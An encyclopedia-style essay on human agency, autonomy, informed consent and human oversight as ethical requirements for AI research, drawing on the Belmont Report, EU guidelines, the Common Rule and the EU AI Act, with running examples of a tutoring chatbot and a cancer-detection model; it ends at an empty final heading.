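# Human agency, autonomy and oversight as ethical requirements for AI research

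## Where the requirement comes from and whom it binds

Respect for human agency is a principle of research ethics. Agency is a person's capacity to make decisions and act on them, and researchers should leave that capacity intact in the people they study or affect. For artificial intelligence (AI), the principle has grown into a set of requirements. Researchers should obtain informed consent, which is voluntary agreement to take part from someone who is able to decide and understands what is involved. They should not manipulate people. They should also arrange for human oversight, so that people can monitor an AI system, understand what it does, and stop or overrule it. The requirements draw on medical ethics and on philosophical work about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Funders and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have turned parts of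 these requirements into rules, only some of which are binding.

Suppose a university wants to know whether a tutoring chatbot helps first-year students learn statistics. Its researchers give half the class access for a term, then compare exam results. The chatbot answers questions, suggests what to practise next, and sends lecturers a weekly list of students who seem likely to fail. Did the students agree to this, knowing that the software stores their conversations and that they could refuse without penalty? Could the chatbot sway them unfairly, for example by flattering them into longer sessions or playing on their fear of the exam? If the list includes a capable student by mistake, can anyone overrule it?

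### From the Belmont Report to the EU guidelines

Research ethics addressed consent long before chatbots existed. The Nuremberg code, a set of standards for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, became the model for many later codes. But the rules in such codes conflict with one another and fail to cover complicated cases, so in 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to identify the principles behind them. The commissioners met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, deliberated monthly for nearly four years, and published the Belmont Report in April 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the report online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

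The commissioners settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and securing benefits) and justice (sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly). Today's rules about agency come from the first, which requires researchers to treat people as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is reduced, for example by illness or immaturity. The commissioners defined an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on that deliberation. Researchers fail to respect people when they override their considered judgments, stop them from acting on those judgments, or withhold the information needed to form them, "when there are no compelling reasons to do so." That last condition left room for studies that conceal something from participants, and people have argued ever since about how broad the exception should be.

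The Belmont Report uses research on prisoners as its example of a hard case. Respect for persons supports letting prisoners volunteer, since barring them would deny them a choice that others have, but it also supports protecting them from the risk that prison conditions will subtly push them into studies they would otherwise refuse. The report gives no formula for resolving this conflict and says only that most hard cases involve balancing claims that arise from the principle itself. A student whose own lecturer asks her to join a chatbot trial is in a much milder version of the same position, because she is free to refuse but the lecturer will also mark her exam.

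The report also distinguished practice from research, and that distinction is still used to decide which activities need ethical review. It defined practice as work that aims solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. A clinician who tries something unusual for one patient is still practising, because novelty alone does not turn practice into research. But an activity with any element of research should go to review. By this test, a lecturer who simply recommends a chatbot to a struggling student is teaching, while a university that splits the class in half and compares results is doing research, even if it hopes to help everyone.

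The Belmont principles concern what an investigator may do to another person. Later European guidelines set requirements for the AI system itself. The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements that an AI system should meet, starting with "human agency and oversight". AI systems should help people make informed decisions, and people should keep control in one of three ways: a person takes part in each decision (human-in-the-loop), a person watches the running system and can step in (human-on-the-loop), or a person decides overall whether and how to use it (human-in-command).

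The oversight requirement is new. It has no counterpart among the Belmont principles, which barely address the third question about the chatbot, whether anyone can overrule it. The expert group's requirements also cover more people. The Belmont Report protects those who take part in research, whereas the expert group had in mind anyone affected by an AI system, inside or outside a study. In the tutoring trial, that includes the students without the chatbot, whose lecturers may have less time for them while following up with the students on the weekly list. In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers (those who build an AI system) and deployers (those who put it to use), and a university research team can easily be both.

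By then there were already plenty of general ethical principles. SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, had planned to add to them until people in the field advised against another general document and asked for practical instructions (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics*). That work contributed to guidance for EU-funded research, which Dainow and Brey wrote at the European Commission's request (2021, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*). Their method, Ethics by Design, turns ethical principles into requirements at each stage of building a system.

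Dainow and Brey also split the 2019 heading. They made respect for human agency a separate principle, comprising autonomy, dignity and freedom, and grouped oversight with accountability. The separation makes sense, because a lecturer may have full power to correct the chatbot's list while the chatbot goes on manipulating students. But the two principles overlap. One of the requirements for agency is that AI systems must not decide fundamental personal matters without human oversight and a possibility of redress. If the list settled who could stay on the course, it would fall under both principles.

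A separate set of EU guidelines covers researchers who use generative AI in their own work, for instance to summarise those student conversations. The Commission launched the guidelines in 2024 and has revised them twice. The second revision, in 2026, adds advice on third parties who use AI, such as someone who brings an AI note-taker to a meeting. According to the European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, it also warns organisations about "hidden prompts", which are instructions embedded in AI systems that the people overseeing them may never see. The guidelines are mainly concerned with research integrity, but hidden prompts are also a problem for oversight because a researcher cannot correct an influence she does not know about.

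### Three accounts of autonomy

All of this depends on the idea of autonomy. For Dainow and Brey, this means people can think for themselves, decide for themselves what is right, and choose how to live. For Resseguier and colleagues, it is the ability to act on one's own "authentic" desires, free of undue influence, coercion and manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire authentic or an influence undue, and the university would run its trial differently according to which view it adopted.

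Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin opened the modern debate in the 1970s by asking which decisions deserve protection from well-meaning interference. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* presents their answer, the decisions to protect are those a person endorses on reflection. People have first-order desires to do particular things, and they can also have second-order volitions about which of those desires to act on. A person acts autonomously when a second-order volition endorses the desire behind the act. Suppose a student asks the chatbot for a worked solution whenever she gets stuck. If she approves of the habit on reflection, because she learns well from examples, the habit is her own. If she wishes she could resist, the chatbot is satisfying a desire she rejects, and the researchers cannot defend the result as her free choice.

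On this account, the university should give students a real chance to step back. Halfway through the term, it might ask them whether they are studying the way they want to, and let them change how the chatbot behaves. Accounts of this kind are neutral about what people choose, so a student who decides after reflection to do the bare minimum is as autonomous as one who aims for the top mark.

Something may have tampered with the reflection itself. Critics of Frankfurt imagine a hypnotist who plants the second-order volition along with the desire. The hypnotised person passes Frankfurt's test, yet hardly anyone would call the resulting act autonomous. Gary Watson raised the related objection that if a volition gives authority to a desire, something must in turn give authority to the volition, and so on. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop where a person commits without reservation and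 sees no reason to deliberate further. But a term of skilful flattery might produce exactly that settled state of mind. John Christman proposed also asking how the person came to have the desire. The encyclopedia notes that this leaves some odd cases, such as someone who endorses a desire but rejects the means that others used to instil it. Still, a study of a chatbot seems to need Christman's question. A questionnaire in which students report being happy with their study habits would not show that the habits are theirs. The researchers would also need to know what the chatbot said to the students and what its developers had designed it to encourage.

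Joseph Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) covers a person's circumstances as well as her mind. Philopedia's *The Morality of Freedom* lists his conditions of autonomy as options, mental abilities and independence. A person needs an adequate range of options, the abilities to form plans and carry them out, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz illustrated the need for adequate options with two examples. In one, a person has fallen into a pit and can choose only such things as when to eat and when to sleep. In the other, a person shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so her every decision is about survival. Both people make choices all day and may reflect on them carefully, in the way Frankfurt describes, but their options are too limited for them to shape their own lives to any great extent.

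Raz's conditions require more of the trial than a signed consent form. A student who declines the chatbot needs another decent way to get help, such as a human tutor or office hours at a time she can attend. If the department has just cut its tutorials to pay for the software, a student's signature on the form means less. Independence rules out both pressure from the lecturer and manipulation by the chatbot. For Raz, manipulation differs from coercion because it leaves a person's options unchanged and corrupts the way she chooses among them.

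It is hard to say how many options are adequate. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall gives reasons to think that Raz set the bar too low. Wall argues that the right standard is an optimal range of options, that the conditions for even an adequate range are more demanding than people usually assume, and that there is no plausible case for supplying either to everybody. Wall also disputes Raz's view that immoral options add nothing to autonomy, and the book chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds that view too strong as well. Suppose a chatbot's developers make it refuse to write an essay that a student could hand in as her own. On Raz's view, she has lost nothing of value. Wall holds that access to bad options can be necessary for some people, so the refusal could be a small loss, though perhaps a justified one. Wall adds that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which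 is in tension with eagerly adopting new technology. A university that replaces its tutorials with software every few years would face this tension.

Another group of philosophers starts from social life, and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected much of this work in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Feminist writers had been suspicious of autonomy because it seemed to glorify a self-sufficient individual. Relational accounts keep autonomy as an ideal but reject the picture of the self-sufficient individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides these accounts into causal and constitutive ones. On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help people develop the capacity for autonomy, and oppressive conditions can stunt it. On constitutive accounts, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, for example, holds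 that a person is autonomous only if she has actual power over the choices that shape her life, whatever she thinks of her situation.

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows why these writers think endorsement is not enough for autonomy. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city that suits his career, and counts her own wishes as less important than his. As Andrea Westlund points out, she seems to identify with this role wholeheartedly, so she may count as autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Many feminists reject that conclusion because the expectation that women will serve helped form her preference. A tutoring trial could include a milder case, in which a student has learned from years of schooling that her own reasoning is not worth much and gladly lets the chatbot reason for her.

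On a causal account, the researchers would have to ask how the chatbot affects the relationships in which students learn to trust their own judgement, including whether study groups dissolve or students stop coming to office hours. Exam scores would not reveal these effects, and one term may be too short to see them. On a constitutive account, the researchers would also have to ask whether students have any real say over the chatbot's place in the course. Students have little say if the only alternative to using it is falling behind.

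This approach risks condescension. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who live under restrictive customs as dupes, and proposes a minimal test under which a normal adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious impairment and is under no outright coercion. Researchers who kept diffident students out of the trial for their own good would be setting aside the students' considered judgement, which respect for persons forbids. Relational accounts therefore give a stronger reason to change the conditions of the study than to discount anyone's consent.

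The three accounts also overlap more than their labels suggest. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, for example, argues that Raz's account is deeply relational. But the accounts differ on how much a consent procedure can achieve. The commissioners' definition of an autonomous person, someone who deliberates and acts accordingly, is closest to the endorsement view, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Belmont Report presumes that informed consent is the best way to protect autonomy. A consent form can give a student information and time to reflect, but it can't provide a human tutor or a lecturer who holds no power over her grade. If Raz or the relational philosophers are right, the researchers also owe her some of what the form can't provide.

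### Who has to comply

How much of this the university must do depends largely on who funds the research, because the requirements become binding through the grant. Dainow and Brey's guidance has many requirements with "MUST" in capital letters, but its opening pages state that it is not official EU guidance and that applicants for EU research funding need not follow its method.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, puts every proposal through an ethics appraisal. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), written for the university's own researchers, applicants begin by filling in a table of ten categories of ethical issue. The tutoring team would tick at least three: humans, personal data and artificial intelligence. It would have to tick the last even if it had only bought the chatbot. The EU's *How to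 complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) covers projects that only use AI, on the ground that how a system is used can change its ethical character. For any category they tick, applicants must then explain in a written self-assessment how they will handle the issue, including how they will obtain consent and let participants withdraw.

Independent experts help the Commission screen the proposal during or shortly after the scientific evaluation. The screeners can clear it, clear it on conditions (that the team appoint an outside ethics adviser, for example), or send it to a fuller assessment if it raises "serious or complex" issues. The University of Ljubljana guide gives AI applications involving cooperation between humans and machines as one example of such issues, so a tutoring chatbot might well need the fuller assessment. The assessors can write specific requirements into the grant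 agreement or ask for more information. If they still refuse clearance after a second assessment, the EU cannot fund the project.

Even after clearance in Brussels, the team still needs any approval required by its own research ethics committee, which reviews studies on people before they start. During the project the Commission can run checks and in-depth reviews, and after a substantial breach it can order an audit. Penalties range up to reducing or ending the grant. These powers let the Commission enforce the procedure, but reviewers depend heavily on what applicants tell them, and a team will not report a problem it has not noticed, such as a chatbot that flatters students. The two sections of the self-assessment allow 5,000 characters each, with room for more in an annex. The later checks and reviews also rely on information from the grant holders, although reviewers may visit in person.

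In the United States, the Belmont principles became part of federal regulations known as the Common Rule. It applies to research on people that a participating federal department or agency conducts or funds, and it assigns review to an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of research ethics committee. Many universities apply the same standards to all their studies, regardless of funding. The tutoring trial might still receive only light scrutiny, because the Common Rule exempts research in ordinary educational settings on normal educational practices, provided that the study is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn the required material. Comparing two textbooks plainly qualifies, but it is harder to judge whether a chatbot that profiles students for their lecturers is a normal educational practice, and a cautious IRB would want to see the protocol.

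Suppose the company that makes the chatbot runs the same comparison. It shows half its users a friendlier version, measures how long they stay, and keeps whichever version does better. The Common Rule does not apply if no federal money is involved, and the Horizon Europe procedure applies only if the company is working on an EU grant. The company may also deny that it is doing research, because the Common Rule and the Belmont Report define research by its contribution to generalizable knowledge, while the company wants to improve a product and has no plan to publish. However, US rules on trials of drugs and medical devices apply to companies regardless of who funds the trial, and Maryland extends the federal standards to all research on people. Some firms also set up review boards voluntarily. Still, for most consumer software, American research ethics rules cover the university's trial but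 not the company's, although the students may notice no difference.

The EU's AI Act (2024) narrows this gap by regulating AI systems whether or not anyone calls the work research, and it applies to both companies and universities. The Act sorts systems by risk and legally requires human oversight of those in the high-risk class. This class includes systems that evaluate students' learning, including when the results are used to steer that learning. A tutoring chatbot that assesses what students know and sets their next task could therefore be high-risk. However, two provisions partly exempt research.

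Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A chatbot that the university's own team wrote for the trial and switches off afterwards would qualify. A commercial chatbot would not, even when used in a scientific study, because its maker did not develop it solely for research. The exemption also lapses if the university keeps its own chatbot running for next year's class, because the chatbot then serves teaching.

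Article 2(8) covers an earlier phase, exempting research, testing and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore build prototypes and try them out in the laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements, though other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as a term in a real classroom. For high-risk systems of this kind, Article 60 sets terms for real-world tests outside the test environments that regulators supervise. The developer must get the national authority's approval for a test plan, obtain the informed consent of the people involved, and make sure that the system's predictions and decisions can be reversed or disregarded. Even a company with no public research money would then need its students' consent and someone able to remove a name from the list.

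## Informed consent: the strict view and the case for exceptions

Research ethicists disagree about when researchers may study people without asking them. On the strict view, using people in research without their permission wrongs them even if no harm follows. On the permissive view, a low-risk study that an independent committee has approved can go ahead without consent and without wronging anyone. US rules are closer to the permissive view for research on existing data, because they let a committee waive the consent requirement. The EU's AI Act is stricter about testing high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions.

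### Consent as authorisation

The strict view relies on a theory of consent that Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set out in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". One is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. The other is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on an approved form. Each can occur without the other. A student who clicks "I agree" to reach the statistics chatbot the night before a deadline may have satisfied the university's rules, but she has authorised very little if she did not realise she was joining a study.

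Faden and Beauchamp explained what consent is, and the strict view adds a moral claim about when researchers need it. Suppose a researcher reads ten years of a woman's therapy notes, learns something useful about depression, tells nobody whose notes they were and then deletes the copy. The woman never finds out, and her life goes on as before. Many people would still say the researcher wronged her, because it was up to her who read the notes.

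The strict view also has a practical argument behind it. Someone has to judge whether a study is harmless, and researchers who want to run it are badly placed to do so. Participants may also care about things a risk assessment leaves out, such as who profits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb discuss training AI systems on de-identified trial data (data without names and other identifiers). They think that few consent forms, if any, probably mention this use, and that some participants would be upset to learn of it, particularly if private companies benefited. This is the judgement of three specialists, not a survey result, but the participants they describe would have refused if asked.

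### What valid consent must cover

To authorise something, a person must be able to decide, have the relevant information, understand it, be free from others' control, and give permission. Of these requirements, AI adds most to the information researchers must provide.

The students in the tutoring trial should know when they are talking to a machine. This is obvious when they open a chatbot, but they may not realise it when a friendly text message reminds them to revise. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026) tells researchers to inform participants if an AI tool will interact with them or their identifiable information, created the study's measures, influences how the study treats them, or increases their risk. For studies involving its medical patients or their data, the University of Washington also wants consent forms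 to explain what the AI does and, where relevant, whether a person will review its output before it influences a decision. A similar form for the tutoring trial would tell students about the weekly list of those likely to fail, and whether a lecturer checks the list before acting on it.

MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for ethics committees from a US clinical trials centre, asks whether researchers always need to tell participants about AI. Its example of a possible exception is a medical device containing a fixed algorithm that the study does not modify.

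Participants should also know that the AI may change during the study. Unlike a pill, whose ingredients stay the same throughout a drug trial, a chatbot can change in two ways. It can adapt to each user, and Rutgers University's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) suggests telling participants that "it may respond differently to you than to other participants." The developer can also update the underlying model for everyone. If the chatbot gave only hints in September and writes complete solutions by November, the students' September consent probably doesn't cover the change.

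Researchers cannot describe behaviour they do not foresee, but they can tell participants whether the system is fixed or adaptive, as the University of Washington requires. They can also set limits on how far it may change before they ask for consent again. The university tells researchers to consider whether a change could affect a participant's decision to stay in the study. The MRCT Center advises committees to decide in advance which changes should trigger a new review.

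The hardest part to explain is what happens to the data. The Rutgers guide has sample wording on how long a company will keep participants' data, whether it will use the data to train its models, and whether participants will share in any profits. It also includes the sentence "Once used to train AI, data typically cannot be withdrawn." Researchers can delete a student's conversations from a database. But training on a conversation slightly adjusts a huge number of values inside the model, and every other training example adjusts the same values, so no separate record remains to delete. The MRCT Center says flatly that such data cannot be removed. A developer could retrain the model from the beginning without that student's data, but this is usually too expensive to do for one person.

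The usual promise that participants may withdraw at any time is misleading unless the consent form explains what withdrawal achieves. A student can stop using a chatbot and may be able to have her stored conversations deleted, but if the company has already trained a model on them, she probably can't undo the training. The University of Washington requires consent forms to describe these limits, including any limits on removing data that the model has generated.

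Information is of little use to participants who cannot understand it. Rutgers recommends writing for a sixth-grade reading level, roughly that of an eleven-year-old, and the MRCT Center wants researchers to check that people have understood. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than complete understanding, so a student needs to know that the chatbot can sound confident and be wrong, and that the company may keep what she types after the course has ended, but not how a neural network works.

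Whether consent is voluntary depends partly on what happens to people who refuse. Rutgers asks researchers to tell participants about any right to request an alternative or to opt out of AI interactions or analysis. But stating a right to refuse does little for a struggling student if, for example, a chatbot is the only help available with statistics.

### The case for exceptions

The arguments so far assume that researchers can talk to the people they study. But much AI research uses records that someone else collected years earlier, and the permissive view is most plausible for this kind of research. Respect for agency protects a person's ability to run her own life, and analysing a ten-year-old scan doesn't change the patient's treatment, plans or options. She still has an interest in privacy, which researchers can protect by keeping the data secure. Requiring them to find and ask every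 patient could also prevent research that would help others, such as people whose cancer a better model would have caught.

Another argument for exceptions is that patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so perhaps fairness requires them to contribute in turn. Faden and Beauchamp themselves later accepted a version of this argument. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), which they wrote with Nancy Kass and other colleagues, argues that patients have an obligation to contribute to improving care. It also obliges health systems to respect patients' rights and dignity and to spare them non-clinical risks and burdens. One can therefore hold a demanding theory of what consent is without requiring consent for every study.

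The Common Rule follows the permissive view by letting an IRB waive consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) summarises the main conditions: the research poses no more than minimal risk, it is not practicable without the waiver, and the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. The full provision, 45 CFR 46.116(f), adds a condition about identifiable data and another about informing people afterwards.

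Suppose computer scientists at a university have a federal grant to train a model that detects early lung cancer. A nearby hospital has 80,000 chest scans from 2008 to 2018. To find out which patients later developed cancer, the team needs record numbers and dates that link each scan to later files. Nobody asked the patients about research when they came in for their scans.

**Minimal risk.** The Common Rule compares a study's risks with those people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The team will not touch or treat anyone, so the main danger is that medical information leaks. If the hospital encrypts the files and limits access, an IRB will probably accept that the risk is minimal. But the standard becomes easier to meet as companies gather more data about everyone, because daily life then exposes people to more privacy risk.

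**Impracticable without a waiver.** Many of the patients will have moved. Some will have died, though the Common Rule protects only living people. The team could write to the rest, but those who reply may differ from those who don't in age, language or state of health, and a model trained only on patients who reply might miss cancers in the others. This risk is a better reason for a waiver than the cost of contacting patients. The regulation does not define "practicably", so the IRB has to judge how much difficulty is enough. It might well refuse a waiver for a few hundred scans from last month, since the hospital could call those patients.

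The team must show that it could not practicably do the research without identifiable data. It needs record numbers to match scans with diagnoses, but only until the matching is finished. If hospital staff can do the matching and hand over files without identifiers, the request does not meet this condition.

**No adverse effect on rights and welfare.** An IRB would look for effects on rights and interests other than the patient's right to decide, such as those created by the hospital's promises. On the strict view, every waiver affects the right to decide, but the regulation cannot mean that, because then no study could qualify. If the hospital's admission form said that staff would use scans only for treatment, using them for research would break that promise. The MRCT Center similarly asks committees to consider how well the new use matches the original reasons for collecting the data.

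**Information afterwards, where appropriate.** The hospital could post a notice or write to patients it can still reach. But a patient who learns about the project after training can no longer get her scan out of the model. If the hospital told patients beforehand and gave them a few months to object, they could keep their scans out of the training data. The regulation does not require advance notice, though an IRB could ask for it.

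The team would have a good chance of getting its waiver, and might not need one if it changed its plan. If the hospital removed the identifiers before sharing the files, the project would generally not count as research on human subjects under the Common Rule. If the hospital's own staff did the research on identifiable records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, the project would be exempt from the Common Rule, as the Congressional Research Service explains. HIPAA would then require each patient's authorisation, unless an IRB or a similar privacy board waived it.

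The hospital could also ask future patients for broad consent, which the 2018 Common Rule introduced. Patients agree in advance to research that the hospital can describe only in general terms, including the kinds of study, the data involved and who might receive them. But if a patient declines, section 116(f) bars an IRB from later waiving her consent for those uses. A hospital that asks must therefore keep track of every refusal. It can avoid this by never asking and seeking a waiver for everyone instead, which is an unfortunate incentive in a rule meant to protect people's choices.

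### Objecting to the comparison

Another argument for the permissive view is that people seem inconsistent about when they object. A university can give every student a chatbot without asking anyone's permission. If it gives the chatbot to a random half of the students to find out whether it works, people start asking about consent. Yet the second plan exposes fewer students, and the university learns something from it.

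Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this reaction in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants from three populations, covering nine domains that included health care, self-driving car design and poverty reduction. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Some participants read that the director gives all the doctors badges with a safety checklist on the back. Others read that he hangs posters of the checklist in the treatment rooms. A third group read that he randomly assigns patients to one arrangement or the other, then adopts whichever saves more lives. Each participant rated how appropriate the director's decision was in the version they read.

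People often rated an experiment comparing two policies as inappropriate, even though others rated each policy as appropriate on its own. The effect was just as strong among more educated and scientifically literate participants, and among professionals in the relevant field. It persisted when participants had no reason to prefer one option, and when chance determined which treatment people received in every version of the scenario. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect. One partial explanation was a belief that a director needs consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not to impose it on all of them. Some participants also seemed to think that experts already know what works, or ought to know.

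In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disputed the general conclusion. Across six studies of company policies, they found that people considered an experiment acceptable when they considered every policy in it acceptable, even if the experiment involved deception or lacked consent. When one policy was unacceptable, people disliked the experiment less than they disliked that policy. Heck, Meyer and colleagues replied the same year with further studies in which people objected to experiments while approving of the policies being compared. The effect seems to be real in some settings, particularly medical ones, but it is not universal.

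This gives the permissive view limited support. If people demand consent for a comparison only because they assume that experts already know the answer, the demand rests on a mistake. But ratings of short stories can't show whether people are entitled to be asked. Someone who holds the strict view could also resolve the inconsistency by saying that institutions should ask more often before they impose an untested policy on everyone. And the argument works only when both options are already acceptable. It supports comparing two ordinary teaching methods without consent, but gives little support for testing a chatbot that profiles students, which many of them might reject even as a policy for all.

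### What the US advisory committee concluded

In October 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, approved its final recommendations on how the Common Rule applies to AI. *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) predicts that probably only a minority of AI research will require consent. Most projects use data that someone collected for another purpose, and these often fall under an exemption. Even projects that need review under the Common Rule would "very likely" qualify for a waiver of consent. The main exception is research that collects new data from people, for example through a mobile health device, where participants should expect to be asked for consent.

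The committee based these conclusions on its reading of the regulations and did not count actual studies. It wrote that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants' rights and welfare, because the exemptions date from before researchers could easily combine large datasets. Removing names no longer guarantees anonymity. Patients also have little choice about the original data collection, since hospitals keep records as a condition of treatment. The committee questioned whether the line between public and private information still makes ethical sense when people share so much online just to take part in ordinary life.

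SACHRP's most serious criticism concerned harm to groups. Suppose the 80,000 scans include very few from one ethnic minority, and the model misses cancers in that group. The people harmed would be future patients, who may have no scans in the archive. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and SACHRP thought that most boards would take this to exclude harms such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. Similarly, consent forms must describe benefits to participants or to others, but risks only to participants.

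Groups can also object to what researchers study, as the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, did. Members of the tribe had given blood for diabetes research, and researchers at Arizona State University later used the samples to study other subjects, including schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. SACHRP cites the case as evidence that group harms and group values matter in medical research too. The Havasupai could object as a recognised tribe with its own government, but most groups that an AI model might affect have no such body to speak for them.

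More individual consent would not solve this, because a patient who authorises the use of her own scan cannot accept a risk on behalf of everyone who shares her ethnicity. The permissive view also has a problem. It relies on a committee to protect people who are not asked for consent, but the rules discourage that committee from considering the harms SACHRP regarded as most important. SACHRP recommended that HHS re-examine what makes data identifiable and create ways for affected groups to be heard.

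### Practice in 2025 and 2026

HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that HHS also cut the office that oversees IRBs to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as a question for policymakers whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable information researchers use to develop AI.

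HHS plans to revise the Common Rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the revision under deregulation and says it might expand exemptions for certain low-risk research while upholding protections for participants. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the plan, reported on 20 September that HHS was still working on its proposal and intended to change the definition of "undue influence". If the new exemptions cover research on existing data, even fewer AI projects will need consent or a waiver. SACHRP had worried that the current exemptions were already too generous for AI.

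Universities have been writing their own guidance in the meantime. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI, Consent, and Participant Communications* (2026), federal guidance has "declined significantly" just when many institutions want more. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) asks investigators how they will inform participants about AI and what risks it brings, such as bias or false output. The form is meant to get the right information to the IRB at the start, without changing what reviewers expect.

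The University of Washington went further in August 2025, when it changed its interpretation of who counts as a human subject. Its IRB now reviews some medical AI research on de-identified data that previously needed no review. The IRB reviews one stage of development at a time. If the lung cancer team worked there and had permission to train its model on old scans, it would still need a new application or an amendment to test the model in a clinic, where the results might change someone's treatment. But the university still says that low-risk research on existing data may qualify for a waiver of consent, so closer review will not necessarily mean that researchers ask more people for consent.

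Two proposals would give patients more say than the Common Rule requires. The MRCT Center suggests that an IRB consider whether a project's use of AI warrants asking for consent even when the project qualifies for a waiver. Resnik and colleagues want IRBs to consider telling new participants that researchers may use their data to train AI, including for profit-making companies, and letting them opt out where possible. They leave open whether researchers should send a new notice to people already enrolled or seek a waiver. An opt-out is weaker than authorisation because someone who ignores a notice has not given permission, but it does let the people who object most keep their data out of the model.

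A patient's level of protection now depends partly on which hospital holds her scan. SACHRP had warned that leaving the problem to individual institutions would produce such a patchwork. The university documents show only what researchers are supposed to do, not how often participants learn that AI is involved.

### The consent rule in the EU's AI Act

For tests in real-world conditions, the AI Act comes much closer to the strict view. If the tutoring chatbot counts as high-risk, Article 60 requires its maker to have the students' informed consent and an approved test plan before trying it in a university course. The test could last up to six months and be extended once for six more.

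Article 61 requires the developer to tell people, before they agree, the purpose of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, its conditions and how long each person will take part. The developer must also tell them that they can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and explain how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded. So a student on the list of likely failures would know from the start how to challenge her place on it. The developer must document her consent and give her a copy.

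The Act has no general waiver like the American one, so a company cannot skip consent by showing that the test is low-risk and that asking would be impractical. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking people for consent would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms them and that the developer deletes their personal data afterwards.

Students who withdraw can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. But under Article 60, withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out. If the developer trained the model on a student's conversations before she withdraws, it is doubtful that she could demand a new model trained without them. Article 61 also does not list model training among the things developers must disclose. But the Act's definition of informed consent covers every aspect of a test that is relevant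 to the decision to take part, and a student could reasonably say that training is one.

Even if the hospital had been in Europe, these articles would not have required the lung cancer team to contact its 80,000 patients, because they protect people who take part in a live test, not people whose old records go into a training set. The EU's data protection law governs those records, and consent is only one of the legal grounds it offers. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board began consulting on draft guidelines for research. According to *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), the draft would let researchers use broad consent if they added safeguards, such as independent review of each new project. Europe is therefore strict about live testing but allows exceptions for stored data, where the permissive view is strongest.

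### Where the two views part

Supporters of both views can agree that students should choose whether to join a trial that profiles them, that a study with serious risks needs consent, and that a misleading form does not produce consent. They disagree about a narrower group of cases, in which the risk is minimal, nothing in the participants' lives changes, and the research could not go ahead if researchers had to ask everyone.

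The old scans are such a case. On the permissive view, a patient whose scan helped train the model has no complaint if the IRB reviewed the project properly and her information stayed safe. On the strict view she does, because others used something of hers for their own purposes without her permission. Supporters of the strict view might still let the project go ahead because they think preventing cancer deaths matters more. But the team would then be overriding the patients' claims, and it would owe them whatever respect it could still show, starting with notice and a chance to object before training begins.

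Better evidence about data leaks or re-identification could change how many studies belong in this group, but it would not settle what researchers owe the people in them. Defenders of the permissive view would still have to explain why a patient who would have refused has no claim to be asked. Asking patients can also lead to missed cancers, and defenders of the strict view have to say how many they would accept.

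## The view that respect for agency must be designed into the system

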